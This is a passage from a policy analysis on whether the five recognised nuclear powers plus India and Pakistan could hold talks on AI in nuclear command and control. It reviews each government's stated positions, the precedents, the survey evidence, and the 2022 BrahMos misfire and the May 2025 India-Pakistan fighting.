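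None of the measures was written for AI or drones. In her commentary for APLN, Sahar Khan proposes several that would be. Both governments would publicly reaffirm that humans control nuclear launches. A dedicated channel would let them quickly clarify whose drone had crossed the border and what each side's defences had fired at. Each military would also adopt a "pause-and-verify" rule requiring automated air defences to get a second confirmation before taking on more targets during an unclear alert. The two governments would informally agree not to direct cyber operations at infrastructure close to nuclear command.

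She argues that these steps don't require deep trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. They suit the region better than anything a forum of seven is likely to produce soon. A drone incident may leave commanders very little time, and a message passing through seven capitals would arrive too late. India and Pakistan could also each adopt the pause-and-verify rule without negotiating.

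Advocates of a larger forum would point out that India and Pakistan have had these opportunities for years. Their last expert-level nuclear talks took place in December 2012, and by 2024 they had gone 17 years without a new nuclear agreement. Their bilateral talks depend on tolerable political relations, which are least likely when the risk is greatest. A regular meeting of the seven would give their officials somewhere to meet when bilateral talks had stopped, as the P5 process has done for Russia and the Western powers. It would also include China, whose forces India has to consider before accepting limits on its own.

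India has not always preferred to deal with Pakistan alone. In 2012 Pakistan proposed that the two countries exchange information on nuclear safety and give each other early notice of nuclear emergencies. India replied that multilateral arrangements already provided for this. The episode weakens the idea that the bilateral route is the obvious one, but it is little evidence of how India would respond to talks on its command system, because the 2012 proposal concerned civilian safety.

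A forum of seven could not replace the hotlines between India and Pakistan, though a common format for incident messages would make the hotlines easier to use. The two governments would still have to decide who could send such a message without waiting for political approval, and neither the P5 nor the UN can make that decision for them.

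## Whether India, Pakistan and China would take part

India, Pakistan and China have made no known statements on whether they would join a forum of seven. Judging by what their officials and experts have said on related subjects, Pakistan would be the easiest to bring in and China the hardest. India would probably join if China did and if nobody treated India and Pakistan as a pair. The harder problem is whether the five can meet India and Pakistan as fellow nuclear powers without seeming to recognise two more nuclear-weapon States. AI is less of an obstacle, since all three governments already say in public that people should decide on nuclear use.

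A meeting cannot change any country's legal status under the NPT. The worry is that other governments might conclude from it that the five accept new nuclear powers once enough time has passed. China has its own reasons to avoid giving this impression, while India might be happy to encourage it.

### India's terms

India most recently stated its position on AI and nuclear weapons on 19 October 2026 (News India Times, 2026). Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, told the General Assembly's First Committee that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". He said the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*.

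A year earlier, Ray (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, told the same committee that the decision "would be taken by humans". That wording describes what India itself intends to do, while the later "should" applies to every state. The change may only be a matter of drafting, but a government that supports a general principle has less reason to refuse to state it alongside other governments.

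India has also written a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, which its officials could explain to the other six states without disclosing anything about India's nuclear forces. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2025) lists the framework's five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary, described the framework at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *Preserving strategic stability remains vital* (2026).

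Tewari added that India was ready to turn two of its other promises into "multilateral legal arrangements". These are its promises not to use nuclear weapons first and not to use them against states that have none. News India Times called this a notable signal, but Ray had made the same offer in 2025. Neither Tewari nor Ray extended the offer to the principle about humans.

The choice of forum is a bigger problem. India wants disarmament to be universal and non-discriminatory, and Ray called the Conference on Disarmament the world's single forum for negotiating it. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *Statement by India During the Thematic Debate on 'Disarmament Machinery'* (2025) calls the Conference, the First Committee and the UN Disarmament Commission "the ideal forums for deliberation". That is awkward for P5 plus two, because its members would mainly deliberate.

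But India has made exceptions. It joined the five for their fissile material talks in 2011. It also supported a call for the states with the largest arsenals to negotiate a new arms control framework (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting) Nuclear Weapons Cluster*, 2025). India therefore seems willing to accept small groups, at least when it is included or the others are making the concessions.

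India also dislikes being paired with Pakistan. Indian experts told Saalman and Topychkanov that foreigners focus too narrowly on the two countries and underestimate how much China's nuclear modernisation affects the region. Indian officials make a similar point less directly. Tewari said that India's "unique security environment" had shaped its capabilities and that these capabilities were not directed against any specific actor. The name "P5 plus two" would annoy these experts and officials because it groups India with Pakistan, apart from the five established powers, but the governments could choose another name.

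China's presence matters more. Several Indian experts in SIPRI's workshops argued that confidence-building in South Asia was unlikely to make lasting progress unless China took part in nuclear talks. They also saw China's military build-up as an obstacle to any agreement on keeping weapons at low alert. Dawn (2025) reports that India has dismissed Pakistan's proposals for reducing nuclear risks by calling China "the primary threat". Unlike talks between India and Pakistan alone, a forum of seven could meet that objection because it would include China. This is probably India's best reason to attend.

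Some other Indian experts doubted that India or China would accept a formal role for outside countries in South Asia's strategic stability. One wanted Russia and the United States to cut their arsenals before other countries did much about transparency. An agenda on AI in all seven countries' command systems would be easier for such sceptics to accept than one on preventing war in South Asia.

### Pakistan's offers

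Pakistan's main proposal is the Strategic Restraint Regime, which it put forward after the nuclear tests of 1998. In its *Statement by Pakistan at the General Debate of the First Committee*, the Permanent Mission of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva said the proposal "remains on the table" and listed its three "interlocking" elements: resolving conflicts, restraint in nuclear weapons and missiles, and a balance of conventional arms.

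India has never accepted the package, partly because its parts are linked. India might see some merit in nuclear and missile restraint alone, but the whole package would also require it to negotiate over Kashmir, which it regards as its own territory, and to limit conventional forces that it needs against China as well as Pakistan.

India, like Pakistan, keeps asking for restraints that would limit the other country more. In October 2025 Ray told the First Committee that Pakistan could make an enormous contribution to peace by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, as reported in The Tribune's *Pakistan can contribute to global peace by adopting no-first-use nuclear policy*. Most of the Indian and Pakistani nuclear and political experts whom Saalman and Topychkanov consulted doubted that the two countries could ever agree on no first use, largely because India's conventional forces are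 stronger.

General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, renewed the offer in Islamabad on 22 April 2025. According to the conference report by CISS, a Pakistani think tank, he called for "reciprocal measures" to reduce nuclear risk and said the Strategic Restraint Regime needed committed partners. The report misdates the event to 2024. Gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on the day he spoke, and India and Pakistan were fighting within weeks.

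Mirza also said in his speech that AI might strengthen nuclear command and control but could upset strategic stability, especially if states in an arms race gave these systems any autonomy. He wanted new confidence-building arrangements for "a multipolar nuclear world" and asked the UN to take up the risks of military AI. These aims are compatible with a forum of seven, though he did not propose one.

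Pakistan went further on 24 November 2026, during a Security Council debate on technology and conflict resolution. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that decisions on the use of nuclear weapons "must remain under human control", according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. He added that AI must never be used to target NC3. The UN secretary-general took a similar view of nuclear decisions, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

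Shah's second demand gives official backing to a step the forum of seven might discuss, a promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems. He addressed it to all states and left its scope open. "Target" could mean using AI to break into a command network or to find a command bunker for a missile to hit. A ban limited to AI would also permit the same attack by older methods. The seven would have to settle these points, but they could at least start from a proposal by one of the two states outside the P5.

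The chance to be treated as India's equal would give Pakistan another reason to attend. In his speech Mirza complained of India's "de jure status as a nuclear weapons state". India has no such status under the NPT, but the remark suggests how Pakistan sees the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India. An invitation on the same terms as India's would meet part of this grievance. Pakistan might still object to a small forum in principle, since Shah also wanted every UN member, including developing countries, to help shape the new technologies.

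### What the two already say

India and Pakistan have reached similar positions on human control without negotiating with each other.

| Subject | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to use nuclear weapons | Humans should take it | It must remain under human control |
| AI inside NC3 | Raises questions but might improve it | Might strengthen it but could upset stability |
| AI used against NC3 | No known official position | It should never happen |
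| Restraint sought from the other | A promise of no first use | The Strategic Restraint Regime |
| Preferred setting for wider talks | The UN's disarmament bodies | Multilateral talks open to all, alongside steps with India |

The agreement in the first row covers only the final decision, so neither government has promised much about software that advises its leaders. Still, it would give the Indian and Pakistani delegations something to discuss without starting with Kashmir.

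India and Pakistan would have many other disputes to argue about. In the First Committee in October 2026, Pakistan urged the UN to prevent an arms race in the region and called for talks on Kashmir, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026). India used its right of reply on 9 October, when its representative, Anmol Sher Singh Bedi, said that it would "not bow to nuclear blackmail" and would make no distinction between those who sponsor terrorism and those who mastermind it, as The Tribune's *Will not bow to nuclear blackmail* reported.

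Bedi accused Pakistan of relying on its nuclear weapons to limit the consequences of violence below the level of conventional war. He acknowledged that concerns about escalation were "legitimate", according to The New Indian Express' *India slams Pakistan at UN* (2026). He also urged suppliers of nuclear technology and advanced weapons to be more vigilant, probably with China in mind, which supplies Pakistan with both.

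Ten days later, in the same committee, Tewari said that humans should decide on nuclear use. In the week of Pakistan's Security Council speech, India's ambassador to the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, also called for human oversight of AI in armed conflicts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). India and Pakistan made these statements while barely speaking to each other, so they can hold the same position on AI as long as neither has to concede anything to the other.

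### China's objection

Chinese experts gave Saalman and Topychkanov two reasons for opposing nuclear talks between China, India and Pakistan: China would have to take sides, and it would have to acknowledge both neighbours as nuclear weapon states. No official Chinese statement of this objection has been found, but the objection is consistent with China's refusal to discuss nuclear issues with India because India is outside the NPT.

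China's worry about taking sides would be less serious in a larger group. In talks with only India and Pakistan, China would have to support Pakistan or disappoint it whenever the two disagreed. In a group of seven, Russia or the United States could respond first, and China could say nothing. Keeping the agenda to AI and leaving out Kashmir would help. China and India would both want that, but Pakistan might not, because it sees the dispute as the source of the nuclear danger.

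Adding members does not reduce the worry about status and might increase it, because China would be sitting with India and Pakistan in a group whose members had nothing obvious in common except nuclear weapons. The chain argument for a larger forum also appeals less to Chinese experts, since most of those at SIPRI's workshops denied that China had much effect on nuclear relations between India and Pakistan.

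A few of the experts were more flexible. One suggested that China and India might agree on a restraint regime that included a mutual promise of no first use, which both already make unilaterally. Another thought that China, India and Pakistan could formalise their practice of keeping weapons at low alert. A third proposed unofficial talks between China and India, and wider discussions that could lead to a "transregional concert" of nuclear powers. Such a concert would be close to the P5 plus two idea, though the expert was reluctant to give details.

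This last expert suggested holding the wider discussions in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the Shangri-La Dialogue or the Quad. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan but none of the Western powers. The Shangri-La Dialogue is a large annual defence conference in Singapore. The Quad consists of the United States, India, Japan and Australia, so China and Pakistan are not members. None of the three chooses participants because they have nuclear weapons. In the first two, China could therefore discuss nuclear risks with India and Pakistan without accepting either as a member of a group defined by nuclear weapons.

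Chinese scholars also seem comfortable with human control in South Asia. According to CISS, Xia Liping of Tongji University told the Islamabad conference that India and Pakistan needed reliable hotlines and advance notice of military activities, and should keep nuclear decisions fully under human control. He also recommended hotlines for AI and NC3, but between China and the United States. He evidently saw the two relationships as separate, and the forum's advocates would have to persuade people like him to connect them.

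A Russian expert in SIPRI's workshops took almost the opposite view to China's. He thought that engagement with South Asia would remain difficult until other countries recognised India's and Pakistan's nuclear status and China joined arms control with Russia and the United States. If he is right, a meeting that avoided recognition would disappoint India and Pakistan. But India met the five in 2011 although none of them had accepted it as a nuclear-weapon State, which suggests that he is wrong, at least about talks on a narrow subject.

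### The thaw between India and China

Relations between India and China have improved since October 2024, when they reached an agreement on patrols along their disputed border. One sign that this has reached discussions of military AI came in September 2026, when Sujan Chinoy, the head of India's main defence think tank, spoke for the first time at the Xiangshan Forum, the Chinese military's security conference in Beijing. He called for international norms on military AI before such systems reach the battlefield, according to Business Standard's *Global norms for military AI needed before battlefield deployment* (2026).

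Chinoy was one of nearly 2,000 participants, and the report does not mention any discussion of nuclear weapons. But his visit suggests that an Indian expert with good access to the government can now discuss military AI in Beijing without embarrassing either side. An unofficial meeting on AI and nuclear command would be a natural next step. An official one would still require China to drop or work around its objection about the NPT.

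### Forums where they already meet

China has often attended meetings on nuclear matters with India and Pakistan. The three were the only nuclear-armed states to take part in a UN meeting on nuclear disarmament in September 2025, where 95 states or groups spoke, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons*. Several longer-running forums offer better evidence of whether such meetings confer recognition.

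The Conference on Disarmament is the oldest of these forums. India and Pakistan were members before their 1998 tests and kept their seats afterwards. The Conference has since discussed subjects including fissile material, weapons in space, and assurances to states without nuclear weapons. India's status comes up whenever it calls itself a nuclear-weapon State there, but the other members can hear this without accepting it. China and Pakistan were in the audience in February when Misri told the Conference that humans would decide on nuclear use, and his speech did not change any state's status.

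Between 2010 and 2016, leaders from about 50 countries met at four Nuclear Security Summits to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. China, India and Pakistan sent delegations to all four. The first summit's communiqué covered material used in weapons, but it assigned the duty of guarding it to "States", so nobody had to list which ones had weapons. Recognition as a nuclear power was not a serious obstacle, though Pakistan raised the old grievance over status indirectly at the first summit by asking for civilian nuclear technology on non-discriminatory terms.

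The United States started Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) in 2019. Officials from about 40 countries, with and without nuclear weapons, met informally to discuss why states keep these weapons, how well disarmament bodies work, and how to reduce nuclear risks in the meantime. India and Pakistan both took part, and neither is known to have demanded or gained recognition as a nuclear power by doing so. China's involvement was more limited and is harder to establish, so CEND is better evidence about India and Pakistan than about China.

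These precedents answer the narrow version of China's objection, because they show that sitting with India and Pakistan, even to discuss nuclear risks, does not amount to accepting them as nuclear-weapon States. But all these forums included many countries without nuclear weapons, so an invitation implied nothing about whether a country had them. In a forum of seven, states would qualify to attend by having nuclear weapons.

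The fissile material talks of 2011 are a closer match, since the group was small and China's view of India's nuclear status did not change afterwards. But Pakistan may not have attended, so the talks cannot show how China would behave with both neighbours present. The governments also had a treaty to discuss, which gave them a reason to meet other than their nuclear status.

### Ways to meet without recognition

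The simplest device is a disclaimer. The seven could open every meeting and document by stating that taking part does not affect any state's position on anyone's status under the NPT. India and Pakistan have used this kind of language with each other. At Simla in 1972, they agreed to respect the line of control in Kashmir "without prejudice to the recognised position of either side". This wording let them sign despite a disagreement over Kashmir that continues today.

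The document would have to describe its participants neutrally, for example as "participating states". India would probably stay away if the document repeated the Security Council's statement that India and Pakistan cannot be nuclear-weapon States, and China probably would too if it called all seven "nuclear-weapon States". Some NPT members would object to the meeting whatever the wording, and the five recognised nuclear powers would have to explain the meeting to them.

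A host without nuclear weapons, such as Switzerland or a UN institute, could make the meeting look less like an exclusive club by issuing the invitations and taking part in the discussion. The subject could also help, because if the meeting were about the safety of AI in nuclear command, there would be an obvious reason to invite every government that operates a nuclear command system and is willing to talk about it.

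The seven could also issue parallel national statements instead of a joint text. Governments at the Nuclear Security Summits made voluntary pledges of their own, which diplomats called "house gifts". In the Shanghai communiqué of 1972, the United States and China each stated its own views on the questions that divided them.

Most of the material for these statements already exists. All seven governments except Russia's have said publicly that humans should take or control the decision to use nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, though outside the NPT, are therefore closer to China, France, the UK and the US on this point than Russia is.

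The governments could publish such statements without creating a forum. All seven belong to the Conference on Disarmament, which circulates its members' papers without asking the others to approve them. It circulated India's 2007 paper on disarmament as document CD/1816. Each government could submit a page on AI and nuclear decisions, and India would have little reason to object to a venue it has already used. But no government would have to answer questions about what its page meant. A meeting of the seven would be useful mainly because they could put those questions to each other.

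Track 2 talks could come first, since experts cannot recognise India or Pakistan as nuclear powers on behalf of a government. The talks would need experts from all seven countries. The conference in Islamabad had speakers from China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as well as Pakistan, but CISS lists none from India or France. Chinoy's visit to Beijing brought Indian and Chinese views together, and an organiser would have to add Pakistani participants. A first meeting of all seven might only compare the existing national statements and note which terms the participants understood differently.

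India may not want the talks to stay unofficial for long. When the General Assembly voted in 2025 on a group of experts to study disarmament verification, India's Permanent Mission to the UN insisted that governments appoint the experts and that the group work by consensus. That group had a formal UN mandate, so India might be more relaxed about an academic workshop. But if it took the same view of AI in nuclear command, the organisers would need to involve officials early, perhaps in a personal capacity, and China would have to decide whether it could send any.

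## How AI could raise nuclear danger in South Asia

The seven governments could most easily agree on a pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, because six of them already say something like it. The pledge would protect India and Pakistan mainly against a machine launching a weapon on its own. Most analysts of the region worry more about dangers that remain even when a person makes the decision. Software could help one country find the other's nuclear forces, and drones, cyberattacks and false reports could rush leaders into a bad decision.

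*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study for BASIC, uses the RAND Corporation's distinction between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government intends to intensify the conflict. It is inadvertent when a government does something it thinks acceptable but the other side sees as crossing a line. It is accidental when nobody intended the act, as with a technical failure. A pledge of human control guards mostly against accidental escalation. It does less to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which people are in full control but have misjudged each other.

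### AI inside nuclear command

Suppose Pakistani radar picks up a fast object crossing the border. Warning software wrongly classifies it as a nuclear-capable missile, and a second program combines this with reports of Indian troop movements and raises its estimate of the probability of an attack. An officer passes the warning to the prime minister, who has a few minutes to respond. The same could happen in India.

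Both countries leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to political leaders. India has said since 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and its Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. In Pakistan, the prime minister convenes the National Command Authority, which directs the arsenal and has the Strategic Plans Division as its headquarters.

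India does not seem close to automating its nuclear command, control and communications. Patil and Rawat (2025), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, see no prospect of it in the short to medium term, citing political and military priorities, limited resources and the immaturity of India's military AI. Both work at the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, and Patil used to work at India's National Security Council Secretariat, but this is their judgement and not an official statement. India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first also supports their view, because a country that intends to fire only after it has been hit gains less from software that saves a few minutes of warning.

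Much less is public about Pakistan. Sahar Khan wrote for APLN in March 2026 that AI was not yet running nuclear launch systems in South Asia, and no public evidence of AI in Pakistan's NC3 has turned up. That does not rule out modest uses, such as sorting radar data. Pakistan has more reason than India to want faster warning, since it has not pledged no first use and fears losing its weapons in an attack by its larger neighbour.

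Any error in warning would be more dangerous if India could launch missiles at short notice, because there would be less time to discover that a machine had misread a signal. Separately from any use of AI, India increasingly stores its missiles in sealed tubes that allow the warhead to stay attached, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022). Former Indian officials have reportedly said that part of the force meant for Pakistan could be ready within seconds or minutes, rather than the hours outsiders had assumed.

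At a meeting that BASIC held in Istanbul in February 2025, Indian and Pakistani experts strongly agreed that taking humans out of NC3 would be dangerous. They thought AI could help leaders analyse a fast-moving crisis, but worried that it might recommend escalation. Patil and Rawat would let AI offer suggestions but take no action. Their rule would stop a machine from launching a weapon, but it would still allow a leader to follow bad advice from one.

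### Software that finds nuclear forces

AI could raise nuclear danger even if it is not used in a nuclear command system. AI software can pick out the vehicles that carry missiles by combining satellite and drone images with radar and intercepted signals, and a military can then hit them with precise conventional weapons. The country that owns the missiles may respond by dispersing them, readying them for launch or, in a severe crisis, using them before it loses them.

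India has built parts of such a system for conventional war. Khan describes a Defence AI Council, created in 2019 under the defence minister, and an agency to run its projects. India's forces have AI-assisted surveillance and automated air-defence networks, and have tested loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target. Patil and Rawat add that India is combining precision weapons with satellite-based target tracking and airborne sensors.

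Pakistan has fewer resources but is doing similar work. Its air force has set up AI research centres and, in February 2026, held an exercise called Golden Eagle. Crewed aircraft operated with strike drones and loitering munitions while other units practised cyber and electronic warfare. The army is also investing in AI-enabled surveillance, mainly to offset India's lead.

Nobody has shown publicly that India or Pakistan can find enough of the other's nuclear weapons to disarm it. Sethi judged in 2024 that China, India and Pakistan all had forces secure enough to retaliate after an attack, so none could hope to disarm another. If she is right, AI would have to improve surveillance a great deal before a first strike made military sense.

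Khan would reply that a government that thinks its rival can track its launchers may act early even if it is mistaken. Indian missiles stored ready for use could add to that fear. The political scientists Vipin Narang and Christopher Clary, whom the Federation of American Scientists quotes, argued in 2019 that such storage might let India strike Pakistan's forces with little visible preparation. Sethi sees a different danger, that governments with better surveillance and more precise weapons may use force more readily because they believe they can control what follows.

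India says it develops advanced weapons with China in mind, so it is hard to limit them to reassure Pakistan. At the Istanbul meeting, Pakistanis worried about American technology reaching India, and Indians worried about Chinese technology reaching Pakistan. Participants suggested that the Chinese transfers might be smaller than people assume.

A forum of seven would seat both suppliers, the United States and China, beside their customers, India and Pakistan. That is a better argument for the forum than any in the debate over launch decisions. In BASIC's project report, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia*, Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio (2025) write that third parties also have a duty to reassure each side that their technology will not support an attack by the other. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to discuss its arms sales in front of the other.

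### Drones, cyberattacks and false reports

AI could also confuse or speed up a crisis that began for other reasons. In one scenario, a drone crosses the border at night, and the country it enters cannot tell who sent it. The type of drone is a clue, since India has used Israeli-made Herons and Pakistan has used Turkish and Chinese models, but the launch site may be in dispute, and armed groups can fly drones too. An automated air-defence system misreads the drone as part of a larger attack and fires. Its operators accept the reading because people tend to trust a machine's output (automation bias). The other side sees the firing and concludes that it is under attack.

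A cyberattack could make this worse. Khan points out that an intruder can disrupt nuclear command without targeting it. If ordinary and nuclear military messages share a network, an attack on the ordinary ones could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Leaders who suspect that somebody has tampered with their warning data may decide quickly, while they still can.

False information affects the public as well as officials. Patil and Rawat worry that deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos, images or recordings) could hide a real threat among invented ones and lead people to distrust official denials. Indian and Pakistani experts raised the same concern at a BASIC meeting in Manama in November 2024, but added that AI might detect fakes and network intrusions faster than people.

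The evidence for these dangers is better than for the others, though still uneven. India and Pakistan have used drones against each other, and false reports have circulated widely during a crisis. No deepfake or cyberattack is publicly known to have brought them closer to nuclear use.

A seven-state norm that also covered conventional systems would run into an existing dispute between India and Pakistan. Khan notes that Pakistan wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons, while India prefers flexible norms and resists outright bans. The two states agree on human control of nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not extend to the conventional systems most likely to start a crisis.

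### BASIC's survey of experts

To compare these dangers, BASIC invited 109 experts in July and August 2024 to rate 11 technologies for their effect on India's and Pakistan's ability to prevent and manage crises. Forty-four replied: 20 Pakistanis, 13 Indians and 11 people from outside South Asia. A score of 1 meant a very negative effect, 4 neutral and 7 very positive. The table gives the average scores for eight of the technologies from Indian, Pakistani and other respondents, in that order.

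| Technology | Preventing crises | Managing crises |
|---|---|---|
| AI for information warfare | 2.8, 2.6, 2.5 | 3.1, 3.1, 3.0 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1, 3.1, 3.4 | 3.4, 3.5, 3.3 |
| AI for weapons and their effects | 3.4, 2.9, 2.9 | 3.3, 3.2, 3.5 |
| AI for command, communications and surveillance | 4.0, 4.0, 3.8 | 3.8, 4.0, 3.7 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6, 2.3, 3.5 | 3.4, 2.5, 3.2 |
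| Missile defence | 4.1, 3.1, 3.7 | 4.0, 3.3, 3.8 |
| Anti-satellite weapons that do not strike the satellite | 3.5, 2.6, 3.5 | 3.2, 2.3, 3.1 |
| Quantum technology for command, communications and surveillance | 4.5, 4.6, 4.6 | 4.7, 4.2, 4.8 |

The experts rated AI for information warfare worst overall for preventing crises, and quantum technology best. They rated the AI category closest to NC3 about neutral. That category also includes conventional command systems and surveillance, so its score is an imperfect measure of their views on AI in nuclear command. They were more worried about AI that spreads falsehoods or attacks networks than about AI that helps commanders.

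Indians and Pakistanis differed most over weapons that India has and Pakistan lacks. Pakistanis gave hypersonic cruise missiles, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons much lower scores than Indians did. Repussard and colleagues suspect that people judge a technology more favourably when their own country has it. For each of the four kinds of AI, the Indian and Pakistani averages were within half a point of each other. Each group thought the other country was ahead in AI for information warfare.

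These numbers are weak evidence. BASIC or its contacts already knew many of the respondents, nearly half were Pakistani, and everyone could skip questions. Only 13 were Indian, so one person changing an answer by three points would shift the Indian average by about 0.2. The experts also replied before the fighting of May 2025 and might answer differently now.

After the ratings, participants at BASIC's Istanbul meeting discussed remedies, including unilateral statements on human control and extending the 1988 agreement on nuclear installations to cyberattacks on NC3. Some thought the statements politically impossible unless the five recognised nuclear powers acted first, because India and Pakistan might otherwise limit themselves while others did not. That view was too pessimistic, since India and Pakistan both now say publicly that people should decide on nuclear use, even though Russia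 has made no such pledge.

The two Indian and two Pakistani experts who wrote up the proposals also doubted that the P5 would take the lead, because its Western and non-Western members distrust each other. They suggested three international forums, the UN Security Council, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but not P5 plus two.

### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object 104 kilometres inside India. It crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near Mian Channu. Pakistani officers said it had flown 124 kilometres in their airspace in 3 minutes and 46 seconds. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody, but it damaged civilian property. The details matched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia.

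Indian officials disputed the flight path, placing the launch near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected the missile. The Federation of American Scientists thought the Indian version more likely. If so, Pakistan missed the beginning of the flight, which must have lasted longer than Pakistani officers said. Radar data with such a gap would be a poor basis for any software that had to identify the missile and predict where it was going.

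India had hotlines to Pakistan but did not use them to report the launch, according to Pakistani officials. India said nothing in public for two days, and CASS, a Pakistani think tank, stresses that it explained itself only after Pakistan had reported the crash. In the meantime, Pakistan grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases stayed on alert until 14 March.

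India at first blamed "a technical malfunction", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes that India's air force later dismissed three officers after finding that they had departed from standard procedures. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force told a Delhi court that the missile's combat connectors had been left attached before a road convoy set off. India had a commercial reason to prefer human error to a missile fault as the explanation, because it had just agreed to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million.

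No account of the BrahMos accident mentions AI, and a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would not have prevented it. An agreement among the seven states to notify each other of incidents would have been more useful. But the BrahMos is a conventional weapon, so an agreement limited to faults in nuclear command systems would not have covered the accident. It would have to include any missile or armed drone that crossed a border by mistake.

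Shared crisis links would have added little, because India did not use the line it already had. A call might have spared Pakistan several days of uncertainty, though it could not have stopped a missile that crashed less than four minutes after crossing the border.

The outcome depended heavily on the missile arriving in peacetime. Pakistani officers said they had not tried to shoot it down because their procedures in peacetime differ from those in war. Three years later, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles into Pakistan.

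### The fighting of May 2025

India blamed Pakistan for the killings at Pahalgam in April 2025. Pakistan denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in what it called Operation Sindoor, and fighting lasted until 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early assessment, puts the dead at fewer than 200. It found no evidence that either side's crewed aircraft had entered the other's airspace.

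In May 2025, India and Pakistan both used drones to cause damage for the first time in their rivalry. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that India attacked Pakistani radars with drones on 8 May, and that Pakistan targeted 36 places in India with drones and missiles. The Stimson Center, however, calls the scale of the Pakistani drone attacks ambiguous.

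Each government claimed more than outsiders could confirm:

- India said that its air defences had "effectively neutralised" the Pakistani drones, in a release from its Press Information Bureau. The Stimson Center thinks they largely did, though Indian officials admitted some damage at four installations.
- India also said, in another Press Information Bureau release, that it had jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and finished its mission in 23 minutes. Independent confirmation is lacking.
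- Pakistan said that it had shot down six Indian jets on 7 May. The Stimson Center found evidence for up to four.

Most of what is known about AI-aided targeting comes from one Indian officer, Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the operation and described the targeting in October 2025. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, the army combined 26 years of data with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites on a single screen. Software processed the data to show where Pakistani forces were moving. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, Sahni said a human remained "in the loop".

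The 94 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the army counted as a correct result, and no independent check has appeared. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports Sahni as saying that the tools were not aimed at any one country and that a military language model would be ready within six months. He did not claim that the army had tracked nuclear weapons, but a Pakistani planner could still wonder whether software that followed army units would also follow missile launchers.

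Some of India's targets would have increased that worry, including the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. The choice of targets doesn't show that India meant to threaten Pakistan's nuclear command. On 10 May India also struck with BrahMos missiles, which Pakistan believes can carry nuclear warheads and India says are conventional, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld.

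Pakistan sent its clearest nuclear signal that morning. About two hours after it announced attacks on Indian bases, officials told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, later said there had been no cause for alarm. An analyst quoted by BusinessWorld thought the announcement might have been an indirect request for outside mediation. The Stimson Center judged that the two countries made fewer overt nuclear threats during this crisis than in many earlier ones.

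The 30 former officials, officers and experts McClafferty interviewed gave a similar account. They said both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation. This confidence kept the nuclear risk down, but it also encouraged both sides to go further with conventional weapons than before. However, the interviewees spoke after a crisis that had ended well. A month before the fighting, Repussard and colleagues had asked how far luck explained the peaceful end of earlier crises, and May 2025 did not settle the question. The Stimson Center found that each side sometimes surprised the other, and probably saw some proportionate responses as escalation.

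As far as is publicly known, a pledge of human control would have changed nothing in those four days, because humans chose the targets and decided whether to signal. A promise not to attack NC3 would have been more relevant because India struck the Nur Khan air base, but only if it covered missiles as well as cyberattacks and set a minimum distance from command posts. Without that distance, India could have answered that it was striking an air base.

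Better crisis links might also have helped. The two armies used their hotline to make the final agreement to stop fighting, but the United States did much of the diplomacy that led to it. Sood argues in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that India and Pakistan need outsiders to help them find a face-saving way out, partly because they neglect their own channels in a crisis. A forum of seven would include the most likely mediators. But the United States helped without such a forum in 2025, so the forum's contribution would be to make that help faster or less dependent on who is president.

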